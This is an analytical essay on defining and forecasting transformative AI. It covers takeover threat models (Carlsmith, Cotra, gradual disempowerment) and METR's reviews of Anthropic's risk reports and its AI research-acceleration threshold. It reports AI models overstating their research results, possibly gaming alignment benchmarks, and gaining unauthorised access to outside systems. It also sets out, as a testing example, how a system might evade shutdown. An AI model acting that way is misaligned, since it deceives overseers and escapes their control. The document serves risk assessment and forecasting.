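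The abilities on such a list are hard to test for. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for research on AI were also getting harder to measure.

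A check can also come too late to give early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But by the time it published the review in November, METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July.

These difficulties don't favour the potential version, because a forecaster estimating a system's economic effect needs the same test results, plus a reliable model of the economy.

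### Why economic potential and danger can come apart

AI can have the potential to transform the economy without being dangerous. Suppose that laboratories around the world use thousands of narrow research tools. One predicts how proteins fold, another proposes battery materials, and another finds faults in chip designs. Each tool answers a question and stops. Scientists choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers, and their discoveries make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Together, the tools meet the potential-impact definition of transformative AI. But none of them has a goal beyond its current question or any model of the people who use it, so none could set out to seize anything.

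Carlsmith gave several reasons why an economy might develop roughly like this. Tasks such as translating languages and classifying proteins did not seem to require planning or an understanding of power, at least at the level AI had reached in 2021. Specialised systems may need less of either, and developers might prefer them because they are safer. He thought it possible that the dangerous kind of system "just won't be a very important part of the picture".

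Carlsmith also had reasons to doubt the example as a prediction. Many of the tasks people want AI to do seem to benefit from planning and a broad understanding of the world, and training a system that has both might be the most efficient way to get good performance. He also allowed that a planning system could consist of parts that do not plan, so a set of narrow tools could become a planner if another program connected them. The example therefore works only while people connect the tools. Even if it is a poor prediction, it shows that AI able to transform the economy is not necessarily able to take control.

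Now consider a system with a few exceptional abilities, such as deceiving people and breaking into computers, that is mediocre at most paid work. Suppose it can do 6% of all tasks by value. In the simple model from Davidson's report, unlimited copies of the system would multiply output by at most:

1/(1 − 0.06)³ ≈ 1.2

Five years of 20% growth would multiply output by about 2.5, so the system would fall far short of the potential version of the definition. It might still be able to do enormous harm, so economic potential is not necessary for danger either.

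The mismatch arises partly because Davidson's model weights tasks by earnings. Few employers pay for deception or sabotage, so the abilities that make this system dangerous get little weight.

### Economic potential as a rough date

The potential version is easier to defend as a guide to timing. An AI able to transform the economy would probably be good at science, engineering and business strategy, all of which Carlsmith counts among the tasks that bring significant power. Abilities that broad probably include most of the dangerous ones. Transformative AI and dangerous AI might therefore arrive at around the same time, even though neither guarantees the other.

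Davidson's guesses from 2023 support part of this argument. He expected AI to be able to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. In the simple model, AI that can do 60% of all tasks would multiply output by at least 2.5, about as much as five years of 20% growth. The comparison is loose because 60% of cognitive tasks is a smaller share of all tasks. But if Davidson was right, a system like the narrow one above, which can do 6% of tasks, is unlikely to be able to disempower humanity.

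He also gave a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive before AI was adding $3 trillion a year to the world economy. He took world GDP to be about $100 trillion, with about half of it going to workers, so this corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks:

0.06 × $50 trillion = $3 trillion

The 60% and 85% figures describe what AI could do, while the $3 trillion figure describes what people would actually use it for. Davidson thought the economy might have little time to respond to new abilities, and he did not count AI's work on AI research towards the $3 trillion. He guessed that by the time AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy, it would have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which would speed up that research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8.

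He did not go higher than 15% because the gap between 6% and 85% of tasks is so large. Companies would also be training AI to do valuable work, not to take over the world, and he hoped people would add protections in the meantime. He described the 15% estimate as especially likely to change.

On these figures, potential impact is a better warning of danger than realized impact, because a dangerous system might exist while AI's contribution to the economy was still modest. Danger seems unlikely to come long before economic potential, but it would not necessarily follow soon afterwards. That depends on whether developers build systems that plan and pursue goals. Davidson's "readily" also requires automation to be profitable, whereas a system trying to seize power would not need to make a profit.

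A forecaster who has only a date for economic transformation can reasonably use it to estimate when AI will become dangerous, with a wide margin on both sides. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model can do.

### Carlsmith's three properties

A writer can work out what a misaligned system must be able to do by starting from the catastrophe and working backwards. Carlsmith started from an outcome in which humanity permanently loses power to AI systems. He focused on systems that seek power because he thought people could contain other malfunctions more easily. A system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not try to keep that power when people intervene.

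He then asked what a system would need in order to seek power effectively, and arrived at three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, political strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: the system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
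- Strategic awareness: the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

Each property corresponds to a step in the threat model:

| Step | Property it requires | A system without the property |
|---|---|---|
| The system pursues an objective by planning | Agentic planning | A thermostat |
| Its plan includes gaining power or avoiding shutdown | Strategic awareness | AlphaGo, a program whose models cover only the board game Go |
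| Its plan could succeed against human opposition | Advanced capability | A chatbot that experts can outdo at every task that brings power |

Under these definitions, a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is an agentic planner only if it produces the plan in order to promote its own objectives. A strategically aware system must understand, about as well as people do, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it must use that understanding in its plans.

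The three properties are far from sufficient for a catastrophe. The first of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument is only that systems with these properties will be possible and affordable to build. The next two are that developers will have strong incentives to build them, and that systems which avoid seeking power will be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones which seek it. The last three are that some deployed systems will seek power in highly damaging ways, that this power-seeking will grow until it disempowers nearly everyone, and that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he gave the first premise a 65% chance of being true by 2070, but gave the catastrophe only about a 5% chance. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the first premise is true. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than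 10%.

Planning and awareness are also harder to test than performance at a task. Carlsmith did not assume that it was easy to tell whether a system was planning, and he left open whether AlphaStar, a program that follows complex strategies in the video game StarCraft, was doing so.

Carlsmith defined advanced capability partly by an effect, which creates a different problem. Skill at hacking brings a lot of power when most computers are easy to break into, and less once people have secured them. He acknowledged that the tasks that bring power could shift dramatically as society and technology change. The words "in today's world" in his definition therefore set a reference world, much as "the economy of 2025" does in a potential version. A developer can avoid this problem by listing the tasks, dating the list and revising it regularly.

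A prerequisite that testers could use might read:

Suppose one step in a scenario is that a misaligned system keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down. For this step, the system must be able to recognise that a shutdown is likely and plan to avoid it. It must also be able either to persuade staff to leave it running or to operate on computers that the developer does not control. Its situation must allow it to communicate with those staff or reach those computers.

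The words "either" and "or" matter. If the list mentioned only outside computers, a developer might find that the system could not use them and wrongly conclude that it could not complete the step.

### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

Cotra worked backwards from a more specific catastrophe, in which misaligned AI kills every human. She proposed forecasting "a completely self-sufficient AI population" in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too, because nobody would be left to keep the electricity on.

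Cotra identified the necessary abilities by considering what people currently do for AI. Power stations and buildings wear out, so AI systems would need to run robots to repair them. They could make some extra copies of themselves by improving their own software, but eventually they would need more chips. They would then have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build places to house the chips. As materials ran short or the environment changed, they would also have to discover new science. Cotra wrote that AI clearly lacked these abilities at the time, but that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

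Self-sufficiency is necessary only for a catastrophe that the AI survives. A system whose objective did not depend on its own survival might kill everyone without being self-sufficient. A takeover does not necessarily require self-sufficiency either. Cotra pointed out that AI systems could coerce or manipulate some people into maintaining their infrastructure, and might control the world while relying on humans for physical work. She warned against waiting for a self-sufficient AI population before introducing safety measures.

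Her milestone also depends on what is already deployed, not only on what AI is able to do. Suppose AI is able to operate every part of its own supply chain, but people still build and maintain the power stations. If everyone died, the power might fail before the AI could build and deploy enough robots. An AI with the same software might survive if more robots were already at work.

Cotra called this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their operations once AI can handle every aspect of its own production, because they could then produce more AI faster and more cheaply. Someone who expects them to hold back disagrees with her about how the future will go, and she wants a forecast to bring out that disagreement, which a milestone based purely on ability would hide.

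She doubted that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies are already trying to automate their own research, and they do not face the rules of a heavily regulated consumer business. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could try to do that part of the work itself. This is compatible with Davidson's ten-year estimate for the wider economy, since he too expected adoption in AI research to follow AI's abilities fairly closely.

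The milestone doesn't fit neatly into either the realized or the potential version of transformative AI, because the robots and factories must already exist but the death of every human is hypothetical. The milestone can therefore be met before the harm occurs. It makes sense for a forecast to combine "can run its whole supply chain" with "has enough robots in place". It is better to separate them in a threat model, because testing a model can show only whether it can run the supply chain.

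In a footnote, Cotra considered a more direct target, that AI systems "could take over the world if they were working together". She rejected it as much more confusing, partly because people disagree about what counts as a takeover. For example, they might disagree about an AI that secretly controlled one government, or one that ran most large companies while elections continued. "Could take over" is also nearly useless as a prerequisite, because it only restates the outcome and gives testers nothing to look for.

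An observer can assess self-sufficiency, by contrast, by asking which parts of the supply chain still need people. The observer can also watch for an AI taking steps to become more self-sufficient, which Cotra reasoned it would do if it were trying to take over before it was self-sufficient.

The policy researcher Helen Toner gave similar advice in a 2026 essay about the term AGI. She recommended naming the specific milestone expected to trigger a major change and explaining why it would. One of her examples was self-sufficient AI, because it could do without people. She also noted that some people who have thought most about the subject expect huge transformations that might not produce extraordinary economic figures, which is another reason not to rely on growth as a sign of danger.

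### When wide use is a step towards the catastrophe

In some threat models, no AI system has to plot against anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which companies, governments and consumers hand more and more work and decisions to AI because it is more competitive than people. Eventually people can no longer influence the institutions they depend on.

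The argument begins with why the economy serves people now. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can buy what they want mainly because employers need their work. If AI does the work instead, money no longer flows mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what those workers want. Similarly, a state that raised most of its taxes from AI profits would have less incentive to represent its citizens. A company that saw the problem and insisted on close human oversight could lose business to competitors that did not.

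Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay wealthy, perhaps through shares or a universal basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

In both cases, the AI must be a more competitive alternative to people in almost all of society's functions. It doesn't need agentic planning, strategic awareness or a sudden jump in ability. AI that could replace people in only a few occupations would leave most human influence intact. Economic potential is therefore a much better prerequisite here than for a sudden takeover.

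*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques such scenarios and observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while many jobs still needed people, the AI would never become broad enough.

Even very broad ability would not be enough, because people also have to use the AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar path, in which AI's capability leads to widespread use, which displaces workers until people can no longer afford to survive. A government could stop this path before use became widespread by restricting adoption, even if the software were just as capable. Realized deployment therefore belongs in this threat model, but as part of the situation rather than as one of the system's abilities.

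The threat model should also specify which kind of deployment matters. World output could grow by 20% a year while people kept most of the income and authority, or while they lost both. Kulveit and colleagues warn that strong growth and apparent prosperity could hide people's loss of influence. A definition based on the share of income that goes to workers, or the share of important decisions that people still make, would track this danger better than one based on growth. People would have to act on those measures early, because the loss might be effectively irreversible by the time it was obvious.

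Testing individual systems for misalignment would not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions cannot by itself prevent gradual disempowerment. People could lose control of the economy as a whole even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

### Capability and power

One objection to any list of dangerous abilities is that it confuses capability with power. Capability is how well a system performs the tasks people set it, while power is how much it can change in the world, which depends on the access and authority people give it. An AI that can design an excellent experiment has no power over a laboratory unless someone allows it to order materials or direct the staff. If people keep control over access, the objection goes, they can use very capable AI as a tool, and no level of capability makes a loss of control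 inevitable. Companies would also have commercial reasons to supervise their systems, and regulators could strengthen those reasons.

This distinction is a good reason to list a system's abilities separately from its situation, as in the shutdown example. It also applies to Cotra's milestone, since companies could refuse to hand over their factories and power stations.

But people do not fully control how much power a system has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a misconfigured test connected Claude models to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Some abilities also help a system gain power. A very persuasive system might convince people to give it access that its developer never meant it to have.

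Competition could weaken restrictions too. The objection assumes that businesses will want careful oversight, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict oversight to fall behind. Past technologies give some support to the more optimistic view, since companies have often had to make products safe before they could sell them widely. They are less informative about AI that a developer uses only for its own research, because that AI has no outside customers.

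The disagreement is mostly about whether restrictions will hold as AI improves. A restriction might stop a mediocre system but fail against one that finds gaps better than its overseers do. A prerequisite should therefore specify the restrictions the system would have to overcome. "Able to get past the access controls its developer currently uses" is more informative than "good at hacking", and the developer can retest it whenever the controls or the system change.

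### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic's models relied centrally on an argument that they lacked certain abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its case about misalignment with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Later claims concern whether the models are misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

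Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

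A system's goals matter much less if it lacks an ability that every path to catastrophe requires. This is helpful because evidence about goals is hard to obtain. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote in September that there were no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she noted that training may have taught the models to game those tests.

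The argument works only until a model acquires the missing abilities, so developers have to notice when that happens. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

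## How to decide whether a definition has been met

Whether a forecast has failed or a threshold has been crossed can depend on which version of a definition people apply. The choice of version affects whether a 2020 forecast was far too late, as critics now say, and whether the AI of late 2026 was transformative. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own safety thresholds because of what it expected to happen.

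### The dispute over Cotra's 2050 forecast

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky treated this as a forecast of AGI. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he cited it as a leading example of the "bad AI timelines" that he believed had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding, and he asked people with inside knowledge to correct him.

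Matthew Barnett replied that the report was about a more specific kind of AI, one that could raise world growth to 20% to 30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. He still considered a median forecast of about 2050 reasonable, and his own median was around 2045.

The two men could both be right, each about the event he predicted, since someone can expect AGI in 2030 and very fast growth only in 2045. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggested a question to bring out such disagreements. If AI could automate all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries and robotics by 2028, how many years of progress, at the old pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year?

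To show that Cotra's forecast failed, Yudkowsky would have to show that it was about AGI. Her written definition is evidence against this, but her method supports it, because it used a virtual remote worker as a stand-in and left out adoption time. He would also have to show that AGI came much earlier than she had allowed for. As another commenter pointed out, AGI had not arrived by December 2025, so nobody could check this yet.

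Even an early arrival would not prove a median wrong. Cotra's best guess in 2020 included an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036. For comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord described an exercise from 2017 in which eight researchers, most of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave median dates for AGI between 2024 and 2079. The middle of these was 2034, and a forecaster with that median gives AGI at least a 50% chance by 2036. If both forecasts were about the same event and it happened by 2036, the evidence would favour the earlier date by at least:

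0.50 / 0.18 ≈ 2.8 to 1

If it did not happen by then, the evidence would favour Cotra's forecast by at least 0.82 / 0.50, or about 1.6 to 1. Neither result would be decisive, and the comparison is not valid if one forecast was about AGI and the other about economic growth. Ord thought the 2017 dates had "held up well", and Yudkowsky thought the 2050 date had not. The event had not happened, so both were comparing old forecasts with what they now expected.

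Today's ordinary growth is only weak evidence for Barnett's view, because an AI could already meet Cotra's definition while companies were still deciding whether to buy it. This is easy to miss because, in the passage he quoted from her report, Cotra writes that if transformative AI is developed in year Y, the world economy would more than double by year Y + 4, without repeating her condition about use. If Barnett's date of 2045 includes ten years of slow adoption, his date for the event Cotra defined should be closer to 2035. He does not say in his comment how much time he allows for adoption.

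A third participant chose an event closer to Yudkowsky's concerns, AI able to kill all humans and run the economy by itself. The participant guessed that in 2020 Cotra would have given a date of about 2056 for this, and invited corrections from people who knew her views better. By January 2026, Cotra thought a similar milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, was more likely than not within ten years. If the guess was right, she had moved her date about 20 years earlier.

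One defender of Open Philanthropy in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* agreed that Cotra's timelines were too long and said the main reason was that her model left out how much AI would speed up progress before it became transformative. Davidson's later report included this speedup. Barnett's point about definitions does not resolve this criticism, because faster AI research would bring forward both AGI and AI that could transform the economy. The forecast therefore seems not to have failed, but 2050 now looks late even for the event Cotra defined.

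Barnett's correction also doesn't answer most of Yudkowsky's complaint about funding. A funder trying to prevent an AI takeover needs to know when AI could take over, and a date for tenfold growth is a poor substitute. The same defender's better reply was that the 2050 date had little effect on grants for technical research. Funders and researchers mostly tried to influence the scenarios in which AI arrived soon, which were the easiest to affect.

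### How to score Karnofsky's forecast for 2036

Yudkowsky said in advance that being shown an old statement conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 would not change his mind. He compared such a statement to one from an expert on a sinking ship who gives it a 10% chance of sinking within a week. The figures match Karnofsky's 2016 forecast as Muehlhauser restated it, but that forecast was about transformative AI, which need not be AGI.

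One outcome cannot show whether a probability was correct, but it can favour one forecaster over another. Suppose a sceptic in 2016 had put the chance at 1%, and treat Karnofsky's figure as exactly 10%:

| Outcome by May 2036 | Chance according to Karnofsky | Chance according to the sceptic | Whom the outcome favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives | 10% | 1% | Karnofsky, by 10 to 1 |
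| It does not arrive | 90% | 99% | The sceptic, by 1.1 to 1 |

An arrival would be strong support for Karnofsky, while a failure to arrive would say almost nothing against him.

Karnofsky was also fairly confident that "a maximally thorough investigation" would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%. A critic could try to show, without waiting until 2036, that the evidence available in 2016 did not support those figures.

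The three clauses of the longer definition would not all be scorable at the same time. By May 2036, testers could establish whether AI can do most of the work people did in 2016, which would settle the jobs clause. The science clause also depends on what people later credit with driving a transition, which could take decades to become clear. A scorer might have to record a failure in 2036 and reverse it in 2060. If an AI had all the necessary abilities but its inventions had not yet had time to spread, it would be better to mark this clause as undecided.

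Karnofsky meant the longer definition to help people decide "by their own judgment" whether transformative AI had been developed, so two careful people could reach different verdicts. Anyone betting on such a forecast should name a judge beforehand, preferably one without a stake in the answer. Dario Amodei, for example, was one of Karnofsky's technical advisers in 2016, but he now runs Anthropic and would not be neutral.

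### Whether AI was transformative in late 2026

A definition that requires realized impact has clearly not been met. If the world economy had grown by an average of 20% a year for the past five years, it would be about 2.5 times as large as in 2021, and it is nowhere near that size. The weaker threshold of three to five times normal productivity growth is also far from being met, since recent US productivity growth has been only about 1.5 times its rate in the 2010s.

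The job market has not been transformed either. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Hiring had stalled, but the labour market has been weak in this way before.

AI companies' revenue gives another sense of scale. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take in $68 billion a year, less than 0.1% of a world economy of about $100 trillion. Revenue can greatly understate what customers gain, but even if they gained ten times what they paid, the total would be less than 1% of world output.

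None of this settles whether AI has met a definition that requires only potential impact. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* turns Karnofsky's term into a definition of this kind by describing it as AI "capable of causing" change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Under that wording, someone could accept all the figures above and argue that the AI already qualifies but companies have not used it enough.

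A rough calculation suggests that they would be wrong, at least about ordinary work. Korinek and colleagues assumed that AI could affect 14% of tasks in mid-2026. Suppose, generously, that it could do all of those tasks without help. In the simple model from Davidson's report, unlimited AI workers would multiply output by at most:

1/(1 − 0.14)³ ≈ 1.57

With ordinary growth of 2% a year as well, the economy would be about 1.7 times as large after five years. Growth of 20% a year would make it 2.5 times as large, and AI would have to be able to do about 24% of tasks to match that. The calculation leaves out new technology that AI might help invent, so the potential version of the definition is harder to rule out than the realized one.

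Karnofsky's jobs clause is harder to meet because AI must be able to do the work that accounted for more than half of the world's jobs or wages in 2016. Many of those jobs involved farming, building, driving or cleaning. Office work gives AI a better chance of meeting the clause through wages, but 14% of tasks is far short of half. Todd noted earlier in 2026 that AI was worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days. Newer models can work for longer, but the clause requires them to do the whole job unaided.

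The AI technology clause is easier to judge. On its more likely reading, an AI technology must actually drive a transition, and none has.

### Mathematical proofs and the science clause

The science clause is the closest call, because AI made remarkable discoveries in the autumn of 2026. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). This means that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps, while decades of human work had only reached about n^2.37. In December, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, an old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace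 problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

These results show that AI can do at least some of the hardest thinking in science. But the clause covers "all the necessary functions of human scientists" in developing a technology, and mathematics needs fewer of those functions than most fields. Its problems are often already well defined, there is no laboratory to run, and a computer can check a finished proof.

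AI did much worse when it had to choose experiments and judge the results itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

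One task cannot measure general research ability, and a different method might have suited the models better. The overstated write-ups still matter, because a scientist who cannot recognise a poor result will waste time building on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) found a similar weakness. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had first studied those questions rejected both results.

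To test whether an AI meets the word "unaided" in the science clause, we can ask how much an industry's output would fall if every human stopped working in it, a question proposed in *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026). In every major sector, the answer has always been 100%. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could make any progress alone, however slowly. To meet the science clause, an AI would have to reach at least adequacy in developing a whole technology. The AI of late 2026 could prove theorems, but nobody had shown that it could take a new material or medicine from the first idea to a working product without people.

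| Definition | Verdict in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Realized impact, with 20% growth for five years | Not met | World output is far too small |
| Potential impact, with the same growth if people used the AI wherever profitable | Probably not met | AI can do too few tasks, though faster research might make up for this |
| Jobs clause | Not met | AI cannot do most physical work or many long projects alone |
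| Science clause | Not met | AI still needs people for parts of research |
| AI technology clause | Not met on the more likely reading | No AI technology has driven a transition |

The verdicts agree for now, but they would change at different times. If AI became able to do a quarter of all tasks next year, only the verdict in the second row might change. If robots then learned to do most physical work, the jobs clause could be met next, while economic growth was still ordinary.

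Software provides a measured example of activity growing faster than results. A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang, reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Someone who measured activity would conclude that AI had nearly tripled programmers' output, while someone who counted releases would see a modest improvement, and someone who counted downloads might see even less. A definition should therefore name the result that matters. The study compares only realized effects, so it does not show what AI could do if companies reorganised around it.

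### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

In the same month that US unemployment stood at 4.0%, Anthropic said that it had met a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what its models can do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarised the two conditions in the version that took effect in July:

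1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

The first condition concerns an effect on research, which is much narrower than an effect on the world economy. The word "observes" works like a realized version, because the acceleration must have happened. But "expects" is different from a potential version. Suppose Anthropic had AI that could double the pace of research but decided to pause that research for a year. A potential version would be met, but Anthropic would not expect the pace to double.

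Anthropic's statements moved towards the threshold over about three months. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

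In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote in an amended filing that it had met it. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Between those two filings, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team interviewed roughly 15 employees and examined staff surveys, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain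 the acceleration.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading, but the observed evidence leaves room for doubt:

- The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models.
- METR measured progress mainly on tasks with clear answers, while the threshold refers to overall progress.
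- METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping with research by then, the acceleration relative to the threshold's baseline would be larger. If models had improved unusually fast during some earlier period, it would be smaller.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the article's summary omitted that this applied to well-specified tasks.

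The second condition is easier to meet, because Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. At that share, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the rise, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. AI would then have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This would meet the policy's condition, but not one that required AI alone to double the pace.

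Measures of activity cannot settle this question either. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, warned that this did not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job, but he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could accomplish. His estimate assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. Even if he was right, research might not speed up as much as the researchers did, for instance if they had to wait for computing power to run experiments.

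### Who can certify an expectation

Under the policy's wording, Anthropic decides whether it expects the acceleration. METR can report that the expectation seems reasonable, and Cotra can argue that the observed acceleration is already enough, but neither can decide for Anthropic that the threshold has been met. Anthropic has reason to announce the acceleration early, to warn investors about a risk, but also to announce it late, to postpone public alarm and any safety measures that follow.

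There is still good reason to let a company act on what it expects. If the pace of progress doubles, a threshold based on observation gives a late warning because checking takes time. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, and in that time models improving at twice the earlier pace would have advanced as far as they previously did in 22 weeks.

An observed acceleration is a fact about the past, so an independent evaluator with access to the data should certify it. Public data would not have been enough in this case. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer.

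An outsider can also check an expectation, though less directly. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform. These are the right kind of evidence because testers can compare them with the finished model. Staff opinion is less useful. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that Anthropic's employee survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Expert forecasts can also be wrong. Mowshowitz noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

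Readers cannot repeat METR's check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted information, but the public has to trust its judgment about evidence on which informed people could disagree.

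A company can make its expectation easier to check by giving a probability, a period and a baseline. For example:

"We think there is at least a 70% chance that our models will improve on the benchmarks listed here twice as fast from January to June 2027 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. An independent evaluator has seen our internal forecasts and will publish its own estimate, including any disagreement with ours."

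The company could act on this statement in January, and the evaluator could score it in July. If the acceleration did not happen, the result would count against the company's next forecast, even if the company had been right to take precautions.
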